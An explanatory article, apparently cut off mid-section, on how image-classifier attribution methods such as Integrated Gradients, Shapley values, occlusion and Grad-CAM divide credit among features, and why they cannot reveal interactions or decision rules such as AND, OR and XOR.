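# How attribution methods reveal feature interaction and decision rules in image classifiers

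## What an attribution map measures

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "fireboat". Nobody writes down its criteria. Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores fit the labels on a large set of example images, and the resulting weights are very hard to interpret. Attribution methods are one of the main tools for studying trained classifiers. Given one image and one class, an attribution method assigns each part of the image a number for its contribution to that class's score. An attribution map, often called a heatmap or saliency map, shows these numbers as colours over the picture.

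Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the attribution map is bright over the animal's snout and collar and dark everywhere else. The classifier might combine these two features in several ways. It might need both, so that hiding either one would change the label. Either one might be enough. Or it might compute a weighted sum in which the snout counts more than the collar, and label the image "dog" if the sum is high enough. Classifiers that use these different rules would give different labels to a dog without a collar, or to a cat wearing one.

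They differ in their decision rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for the relationship between input and output that a network implements, and treats the way features combine as part of it. For reading maps, it is more useful to define a decision rule slightly more narrowly, as how the output depends on which features are present and absent over a stated range of images.

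### Logits, features and baselines

A network's raw score for a class is its logit. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise merely because the logit for "cat" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason when generating images that a network scores highly for a class. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the logit of one chosen class on the image $x$, though some of the experiments used the probability instead.

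A feature is a part of the input that a method scores or removes as a unit. It can be a single pixel, a square patch or a region produced by a segmentation program. An animal's snout, for example, is a feature in this sense only if the segmentation happens to follow its outline.

An attribution method measures a feature's contribution by comparison with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from how people assign blame. People who hold a cause responsible for an outcome have in mind a situation without that cause. For object recognition, they chose an all-black image, on which the network's score for the class is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the average image, a blurred copy of the picture and samples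 from the training data as alternatives, and warn that black pixels are themselves features to an image model.

With a baseline $x'$ in hand, one can build partly masked images. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any subset of it. The masked-image value $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when the features in $S$ keep their original content and the baseline replaces the rest:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

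So $v(N)$ is the output on the full image and $v(\varnothing)$ the output on the baseline. For the dog, with the rest of the picture held fixed, the four values for no feature, snout alone, collar alone and both together spell out the rule on that one photograph. (Masking can also disturb the classifier in ways that have nothing to do with the missing feature.)

### Three ways to score a feature

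The oldest of the three is the gradient, the slope of the logit as one pixel value changes slightly:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. They justified using the gradient by arguing that the network is approximately linear close to the image, with the gradient as its weights. Their maps show the gradient's absolute value, so they show how sensitive the logit is to each pixel but not whether increasing the pixel's value raises or lowers the logit.

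The weakness of the gradient is that the output can be nearly flat close to the image. Sarpong and Commey give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. The same thing happens in real networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a March 2017 post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the inventors of Integrated Gradients, describes a photograph that the Inception network labelled "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values and summing over the picture accounted for only 0.000046 of that probability. When the inventors gradually brightened the picture from black, the probability levelled off by the time the picture reached about a fifth of full brightness.

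Integrated Gradients collects the slope along the whole way up. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient over the blends in between, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (image). In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 blends. On the one-variable example, the method recovers the full 0.993. The factor in front of the integral makes a pixel's score exactly zero if the pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a dog's black nose gets no credit however much the classifier relies on it.

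The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is $v$. Imagine adding the features to the baseline one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

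Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose the "dog" logit is 0 on the baseline, 3 with the snout alone, 1 with the collar alone and 6 with both. The snout adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 4. The collar adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought attribution by Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, once the meaning of a missing feature is fixed, only the Shapley value meets three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute at least as much as before in every combination. Computing the values exactly is slow because ten regions have 1,024 subsets and thirty have over a billion,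 so Lundberg and Lee estimate them by regression on a sample of masked images.

Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*) is also common in work on images. It slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the output drops at each position. In one of the paper's photographs, hiding a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the scene stayed visible. In the notation above, the score of a patch $p$ is $v(N) - v(N\setminus\{p\})$, which is only one of the differences that the Shapley value averages.

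*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids of activity. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. For the networks in the paper, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, enlarged to cover the picture. The grid shows roughly where the support for a class lies and leaves out evidence against it.

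### Completeness

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value share a property called completeness: the scores sum to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. The gradient, occlusion and Grad-CAM do not have it in general.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If 100,000 dollars go into the first and 1,000 into the second, the output is 115,000. Against a baseline of zero, the first investment contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000), which add up to the output. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which rank the second investment higher. Both rankings are correct, because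 an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment even though most of the money came from the first.

If the model and input stay the same but the baseline changes to 50,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the baseline output is 62,500. The scores become 52,500 and 0, which still sum correctly. The second investment now gets no credit because its amount is the same in the input and the baseline.

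Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions relative to a baseline, but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

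In a linear model, the attribution scores reveal the decision rule because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. Ancona and colleagues examined when the scores of any group of features sum to the drop in output caused by removing that group. They proved that, for Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the three other methods they analysed, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. This is partly because a map contains too few numbers to describe every rule. Ten regions get ten scores, but describing the classifier's behaviour takes 1,024 output values, one for each combination of masked regions, so different rules can produce the same map.

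### One image and the classifier in general

All the scores above are local explanations in Lundberg and Lee's sense, meaning that they explain a prediction $f(x)$ at a single input $x$. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" for the effect of tiny changes and "global" for the effect relative to a baseline, but both still describe one input.) If the map for one photograph highlights a dog's collar, that is evidence about that photograph. A single map cannot test whether the classifier uses collars to recognise dogs, because that claim covers many photographs, including those of dogs without collars.

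"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, lists rule extraction among the method's uses. In its text example, a network sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and the attributions picked out "total number" as a trigger for a numeric answer, which is a rule with a single cue. In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues write that they had not dealt with "the interactions between the input features or the logic employed by the network". Their blog post explains that this limit comes from the problem as they had posed it, which covers how much each feature contributed but leaves out how the network combines them, so better numerical integration would not reveal the interactions or the logic.

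Researchers have since built methods to address this gap, but common practice has changed less. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra and Clifford (2026) still describe most attribution methods as scoring features separately and overlooking their joint effects. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that in tabular data, features with equal scores often act on a prediction in different ways.

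### Why the rule matters

The practical worry is that a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Sometimes locating the cue is enough to fix the problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Without working out how the network combined hairstyles with other cues such as white coats, they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same. Test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

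A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax on X-rays. Every pneumothorax case in its training data also has a drain, so the classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. The concern is realistic. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained networks on full chest X-rays for five diagnoses, including pneumothorax. The networks did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. Some of the information the networks used may have been legitimate, since signs of certain conditions lie just outside the outline of the lungs, but the researchers also suspect spurious cues.

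Suppose the map for a patient treated for a pneumothorax is bright over both the edge of the lung and the chest drain. If the classifier needs both features, it will miss untreated patients, for whom a detector is most useful. If either feature is enough, it will detect those patients but also flag people who have a drain for some other reason. If it adds the two features up, the result depends on their weights and on how visible the air is. All of these classifiers can score perfectly on the training set as long as it has no patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

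## Why the same map can come from different decision rules

All three possible rules for the pneumothorax detector can produce the same attribution map. An example with two patches, A and B, is enough to show how. The image contains both patches, the baseline contains neither, and the output on the baseline is zero. The outputs with A alone, with B alone and with both then determine the decision rule on this image.

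### Four rules for two patches

The averaging rule gives 0.5 for each patch present. AND gives 1 only if both patches are present, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one patch is present, so its output on the full image is 0.

For two patches, the Shapley value averages what A adds when it comes first and second:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

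(Because absent patches take fixed baseline values, this is the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, call Baseline Shapley.)

| Rule | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | A added first | A added second | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
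| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

B gets the same score as A under every rule. Averaging, AND and OR therefore produce identical maps, in which both patches score one half. The XOR map is blank, like that of a classifier that ignores the picture, even though hiding either patch raises the XOR output from 0 to 1.

The tie doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose each patch alone gives an output of $c$ and both together give 1. The Shapley value of each is then $\tfrac12 c + \tfrac12(1-c) = \tfrac12$, whatever $c$ is. AND ($c = 0$), averaging ($c = 0.5$) and OR ($c = 1$) therefore have the same map, as does a classifier with $c = 0.9$ or $c = -3$. Any other method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable patches equal scores must also give each patch one half, because completeness makes the scores sum to 1.

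Integrated Gradients also depends on the output for patches that are partly faded in. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0, where a patch shows the baseline, to 1, where it shows its original content. The next table lists the simplest smooth version of each of the four rules and its slope in $x_1$ along the straight path $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$.

| Rule | Smooth version | Slope along the path | Integrated Gradients for A |
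|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 |
| AND | $x_1 x_2$ | $\alpha$ | 0.5 |
| OR | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | $1 - \alpha$ | 0.5 |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1 x_2$ | $1 - 2\alpha$ | 0 |

Under AND, the slope rises from 0 to 1 along the path to the image, and under OR it falls from 1 to 0. The integral averages the slope over the path, so the scores don't show whether it rose or fell. The scores equal the Shapley values because all four functions are multilinear, meaning linear in each input when the others are fixed. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) discusses this match between the two methods.

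Real networks may not be multilinear between the baseline and the image. The function $x_1^2 x_2$ matches AND on all four masked images, but Integrated Gradients gives A two thirds and B one third. So the same on-off rule can also produce different maps, and unequal scores may reflect how the network responds to half-faded patches that never occur in a real photograph.

### Removing a patch and keeping a patch

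Each half of the Shapley formula is a useful experiment by itself. "A added first" is a keeping test, which measures how far the output rises above the baseline when the classifier is given only A. "A added second" is the removal test that occlusion performs.

Either test alone can miss patches that the classifier uses. Under OR, removing one patch changes nothing because the other is still there, so an occlusion map is blank over both. A detector that accepts either the lung edge or the drain would look as if it used neither. Under AND, keeping only one patch has no effect, so the keeping test gives zero for both. Keeping and removing a patch give 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, 0.5 and 0.5 for averaging, and 1 and −1 for XOR, so the two results together distinguish all four rules. The Shapley value averages the two results, which discards the difference between them.

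*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes the same contrast for larger groups. It shows that fourteen methods, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, all compute weighted sums of the effects of single features and the effects of features acting together. Its example is a classifier for study rooms that gives 3 points for a book and 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present, for a total of 5. The Shapley value divides the 2 joint points equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Removing one object at a time credits the whole joint effect to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, which adds up to 9. Keeping one object at a time gives 3 for the book and 0 for the others, which leaves out the joint effect.

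Testing patches one at a time is no longer enough to identify a classifier's decision rule once there are four patches. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 if at least two of four patches are present, and another requires at least three. Both output 0 when only one patch is shown and 1 when only one is hidden, and the Shapley value of every patch is one quarter in both. They differ only when exactly two patches are shown. For all six such pairs, the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so an experiment must include a pair to distinguish them. Interaction indices and searches for sufficient sets are two ways to organise such experiments.

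### Why *n* scores cannot determine 2ⁿ outputs

An image divided into $n$ patches can be masked in $2^n$ ways. If the baseline output, with every patch masked, is fixed at zero, $2^n - 1$ outputs remain, and an attribution map reduces them to $n$ scores. The Shapley value is linear, so adding the outputs of two classifiers also adds their scores. There are therefore at least $2^n - 1 - n$ linearly independent ways to change the outputs without changing any score.

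For two patches there is exactly one, and it is XOR. Adding half of XOR's outputs to those of AND gives the averaging rule:

$$(0,\,0,\,1) + \tfrac12\,(1,\,1,\,0) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$$

Adding all of them gives OR. Because XOR's scores are zero, none of these additions changes the map. With ten patches, 1,013 independent changes leave the map unchanged.

Counting alone doesn't prove the point, because a single real number has endless digits and a contrived method could encode the whole table of outputs in them. Linear methods can't do this, and by a standard theorem of topology, neither can any method whose scores vary continuously with the outputs. A heatmap that encoded the rule this way would also be useless to a reader, because the differences would be too small to see.

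### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines what scores reveal about a different kind of behaviour, namely how the output responds when one feature changes moderately around its current value. Examples include whether a slightly brighter region would raise the logit and whether the output responds at all to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

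Their theorem has three main premises. The first is completeness. The second is a narrower form of linearity than usual, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The third is that, for any behaviour near the image that a user might want to detect, the class of possible models contains models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions farther out. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside that region around the image, as a black image normally does.

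Suppose a user wants to tell models whose output rises with the feature from models whose output falls, and may look only at the scores. The test's sensitivity is its chance of recognising a rising model, and its specificity is its chance of correctly passing a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

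which is no better than a coin toss. A test with a sensitivity of 80% must wrongly flag some falling models at least 80% of the time.

Suppose a model's output depends on a single feature, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, it also starts at 0 but rises to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 1 when the feature reaches 1. The feature's score is 1 in both models, but increasing the feature further raises the first output and lowers the second. Changing the output at the baseline can give the feature any score in either kind of model. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output is independent of the feature.

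This example doesn't combine features, so it is a separate problem from the tie between AND and OR. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't directly cover patches that are only ever present or absent. The researchers expected the proof to carry over to discrete inputs only if those inputs take more than a few values. The two-patch example is therefore more relevant to on-off rules.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and trained networks may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment. They proved that, for a very simple family of one-variable polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs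 (CIFAR-10). On 20 test images per collection, they sampled ten pixels, varied each by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and which pixels mattered most. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all did about as well as guessing, although the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiment tested only single pixels, so it doesn't show how well the score of a large patch predicts the effect of changing that patch.

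Several approaches still work despite the theorem. For small enough changes, the gradient answers the question perfectly. If the model is linear, every method they considered recovers its behaviour. One can also always skip the scores and query the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For ten watermark pixels, and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculated that roughly 20,000 queries would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, but with a few large patches there are few enough masked images to test them all.

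Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, found a similar boundary for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the gradient is bounded and cannot change too fast. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy each one by adjusting its output on a tiny part of the input space. This standard is demanding because an explanation must let a user rule something out with certainty. The researchers leave open whether many explanations could make some models much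 more probable than others, which is closer to how people use explanations.

### Dividing credit

Defenders of attribution can reply that its purpose was to divide credit, not to recover a function. The history supports them, since Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing method from economics, in which the function gives the cost of a project and the scores are the participants' shares. Suppose two towns share the cost of a road that either would have built alone, or of a bridge that is worth building only if both take part. An even split is reasonable in both cases, but it doesn't show what would happen if one town withdrew. The other town would then pay the full cost of the road, whereas the bridge would not be built.

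Deng and colleagues set out three principles for a fair division. A feature should get all of its separate effect, a joint effect should go only to the features involved, and those features should together receive all of it. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet all three principles, but none of the principles requires that a reader be able to recover the joint effects from the shares.

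This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't cover many of the ways people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues point to Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied the entry criteria of cancer trials and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That is a claim about what would happen if the criterion were dropped, and the XOR example shows that a score of zero is not enough to support it.

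Attribution is still useful for showing how a score breaks down relative to a baseline. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score for one molecule and all other pairs contributed −3%. Attribution can also help with debugging. In a related network, the same researchers noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to examine the architecture, and they found that it didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. Günther and colleagues also accept attribution as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, but not as reliable evidence in legal or safety-critical settings.

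### Changing how the credit is divided

A better way of dividing the output among features might carry more information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, blame the Shapley value's linearity, which makes many changes to the outputs invisible in the scores. They want a ranking in which adding features in order of their scores raises the output early. They constructed two sets of outputs for four features where the Shapley ranking was the best possible for each set but the worst possible for their sum.

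Their alternative looks for the additive model that comes closest to all the masked outputs,

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

and uses its coefficients $\phi_i$ as scores. An exponent $p$ sets how heavily large errors count. With $p = 2$ the method is still linear, and with other values above 1 it generally is not. On tabular data, the best of their nonlinear methods ranked features better than the best linear one on ten of twelve datasets, though often by a small margin and with no single method winning throughout.

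For any $p$ above 1, the best fit still gives both patches a score of 0.5 for averaging, AND and OR, and 0 for XOR. The two scores are equal because the methods still require interchangeable features to get equal scores. The fit's constant $b$ does distinguish the first three rules, since it is −0.25 for AND, 0 for averaging and 0.25 for OR. But $b$ belongs to no patch, so it doesn't appear on the map.

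The new methods also have the problem behind the impossibility theorem. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to them, because they don't satisfy completeness in general. But if only one feature matters, the additive fit is exact and that feature's score is again the output on the image minus the output on the baseline, so the rising and falling models still get the same score.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, tried another way of dividing credit, the least core, on image classifiers. It keeps completeness but replaces averaging with a stability condition. A group of patches has a shortfall if it receives less credit than the output it achieves by itself, and the least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Several divisions can meet this condition. Under AND, every split of the credit between the two patches does, from all for A to all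 for B. In their tests on natural photographs, the researchers chose the most even division, which brings back the tie at one half.

The least core can still give a less misleading score than the Shapley value. In a photograph of a stove, Nagarajan and colleagues found that adding the fire raised the "stove" logit when little else was visible. When much of the stove was visible, adding the fire could lower the logit, in one case from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least core score was 0.85. The least core score better fits the fire's limited usefulness, but neither score shows that the fire's effect changes direction. The researchers found the reversal by adding the fire to many partly masked versions of the picture and plotting the change in the logit against the logit without the fire.

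## How regions that act jointly are found

Regions interact when the effect of one depends on which others are visible, as the effect of the fire did in the stove photograph. The size of an interaction is the difference between the regions' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Measuring it for one pair takes four masked images. It is harder to choose which of the many pairs and larger groups to test.

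### Interaction as a departure from a sum

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use a standard definition: a set of features interacts if one cannot write the function as a sum of parts that each leave out a feature of the set. For two regions A and B, the test is whether

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

differs from zero. Written as $[v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(\varnothing)]$, it is A's effect when B is visible minus A's effect when B is hidden. In other words, it is the result of the removal test minus that of the keeping test, the difference that the Shapley value discards. It comes to 0 for the averaging rule, +1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR, so it separates the three rules that share a map. For the dog with a logit of 3 for the snout, 1 for the collar and 6 for both, it is 2.

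A positive interaction usually means synergy and a negative one redundancy, but this holds only for regions that raise the output. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, studied a language model that rates film reviews. In one sentence, "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" interacted positively because each additional negative word lowered the rating by less. Likewise, if two image regions each lower the "dog" logit by 3 alone, and by only 3 together, they are redundant but their interaction is +3. The sign is therefore hard to interpret without knowing each region's separate effect.

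For inputs that vary continuously, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative,

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j},$$

which measures how the slope in one pixel changes as another pixel changes. The table of these derivatives for all pairs of pixels is the Hessian matrix. Tsang and colleagues connect the two measures geometrically. The four masked images are the corners of a rectangle, and the interaction is zero if a flat plane passes through the four outputs. If the rectangle is tiny, dividing the interaction by the lengths of its two sides approximates the derivative. For the smooth versions of the four rules, the derivative is 0, 1, −1 and −2 everywhere, the same as the differences above. In a trained network it varies from place to place, so its value at the image may say little about what happens when a whole region disappears.

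The Harsanyi dividend extends the difference to larger sets:

$$d(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

The dividend of a subset $T$ is the part of $v(T)$ that remains after subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets of $T$. For a pair, it equals $I(A,B)$. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls it the Möbius transform and notes that the dividends of all subsets of $S$ add up to $v(S)$. The complete list of dividends therefore holds the same information as the complete list of masked outputs. In the study-room example, the book has a dividend of 3, the trio of book, desk and lamp has a dividend of 2, and all others are zero. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its subset. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) also uses this formula.

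Dividends also separate the two four-patch classifiers that no single-patch test could tell apart. If the classifier needs at least two patches, every pair has a dividend of 1, every trio −2 and the full set 3. If it needs at least three, these dividends are 0, 1 and −3. But dividends are not easy to interpret, because even a short rule like "at least two of four" produces interactions of every size with alternating signs.

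### The output scale

Whether two regions interact depends on which output one measures. Take a two-class classifier whose logit is −6 with neither region visible, −2 with either one and 2 with both. (The other class's logit stays at zero, so the probability depends on this logit alone.)

| Output | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −6 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.0025 | 0.1192 | 0.1192 | 0.8808 | 0.64 |
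| Natural log of the probability | −6.002 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.127 | −1.88 |
| Label, with a cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each region adds 4 to the logit whether or not the other is visible, so the regions' effects are additive on that scale. The probability is an S-shaped function of the logit, so equal steps in the logit can change it by different amounts. Revealing the first region moves the logit from −6 to −2 and raises the probability by about 0.12. Revealing the second moves the logit from −2 to 2 and raises the probability by 0.76, which looks like synergy. The log of the probability shows redundancy instead, because it rises less with the second region than with the first. The final label follows an AND rule, since it is positive only when both regions are visible.

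All of these rows are correct, but a reported interaction means little without its scale. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, argue for using log probabilities in classification. They require features that are independent of each other within each class to show no interaction, and find that raw probabilities and log-odds fail this requirement. Tsang and colleagues use the logit. For a doctor who wants to know whether a pneumothorax detector will flag a patient without a chest drain, the label is probably the most useful scale.

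The replacement for hidden regions also matters, because three of the four outputs depend on it. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. For these networks, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera) avoids the need for a replacement by blocking access to the hidden patches.

### What interaction indices do with larger effects

With more than two regions, a pair has a separate interaction for every combination of other regions that might be visible. The Shapley interaction index averages over these contexts:

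$$I_{AB} = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{A,B\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(T\cup AB) - v(T\cup A) - v(T\cup B) + v(T)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions. The weights come from treating the pair as one unit, adding the units to the baseline in random order, and measuring the interaction when the pair is added.

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object that these scores don't add up to the output, which can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that seem wrong. In their own index, the user chooses a maximum set size $k$. Every smaller set gets its own dividend, and the sets of size $k$ share the effects of all larger sets. Pair scores at $k = 2$ therefore mix pairwise effects with the effects of larger sets. Raising $k$ reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer.

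Tsai and colleagues reply that this favours the largest permitted sets too heavily. Faith-Shap instead fits the best approximation to all the masked outputs that uses only terms up to size $k$, and takes the coefficients as scores. The fit must be exact for the blank image and the full one. Limited to single objects and pairs, the three indices describe the study-room classifier differently:

| Index | Book | Desk | Lamp | Each of the three pairs | Sum of all scores |
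|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 | 8 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | ⅔ | 5 |
| Faith-Shap | 2⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ | 1 | 5 |

The classifier's dividends are zero for every pair of objects. All three indices still give every pair a positive score because they attribute some of the trio's effect to pairs. Faith-Shap's approximation is off by one third for every partial combination of objects, a smaller overall error than Shapley–Taylor's scores would give. However, Faith-Shap gives the desk a negative score even though the desk never lowers the output.

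Averaging over contexts can also hide interactions. For the classifier that needs at least two of four patches, the interaction of any pair is +1 when no other patch is visible, −1 when one is and 0 when both are. For the classifier that needs at least three, the values are 0, +1 and −1, in the same order. The Shapley interaction index weights these three cases equally, so it is zero for every pair, although patches interact strongly in both classifiers. Shapley–Taylor with $k = 2$ gives every pair one sixth in both. Faith-Shap distinguishes the two classifiers, giving every pair −0.1 in the first and +0.1 in the second.

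Computing any of the three indices exactly requires $2^n$ masked outputs. A standard vision transformer divides its input into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, which gives about $10^{59}$ combinations. Heidari and colleagues avoid computing them all by fitting a simpler multilinear model to the original one and calculating the interactions from the simpler model. If the simpler model's masked outputs are always within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, its pair scores are off by at most $4\varepsilon$. On tabular data, the method ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than a sampling method of comparable accuracy. Those experiments don't test whether such a simple model can approximate an image classifier closely enough.

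### Three ways to search an image

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The score $\phi_i$ that Integrated Gradients gives to pixel $i$ is itself a function of the whole image, so a second application can divide it among all the pixels. For two different pixels, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

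Each pixel also has a main effect $\Gamma_{ii}$, which is what remains of its score after subtracting its interactions with other pixels. All the $\Gamma$ values sum to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline. For the smooth versions of four functions, $\Gamma_{AB}$ is 0 (averaging), ¼ (AND), −¼ (OR) and −½ (XOR).

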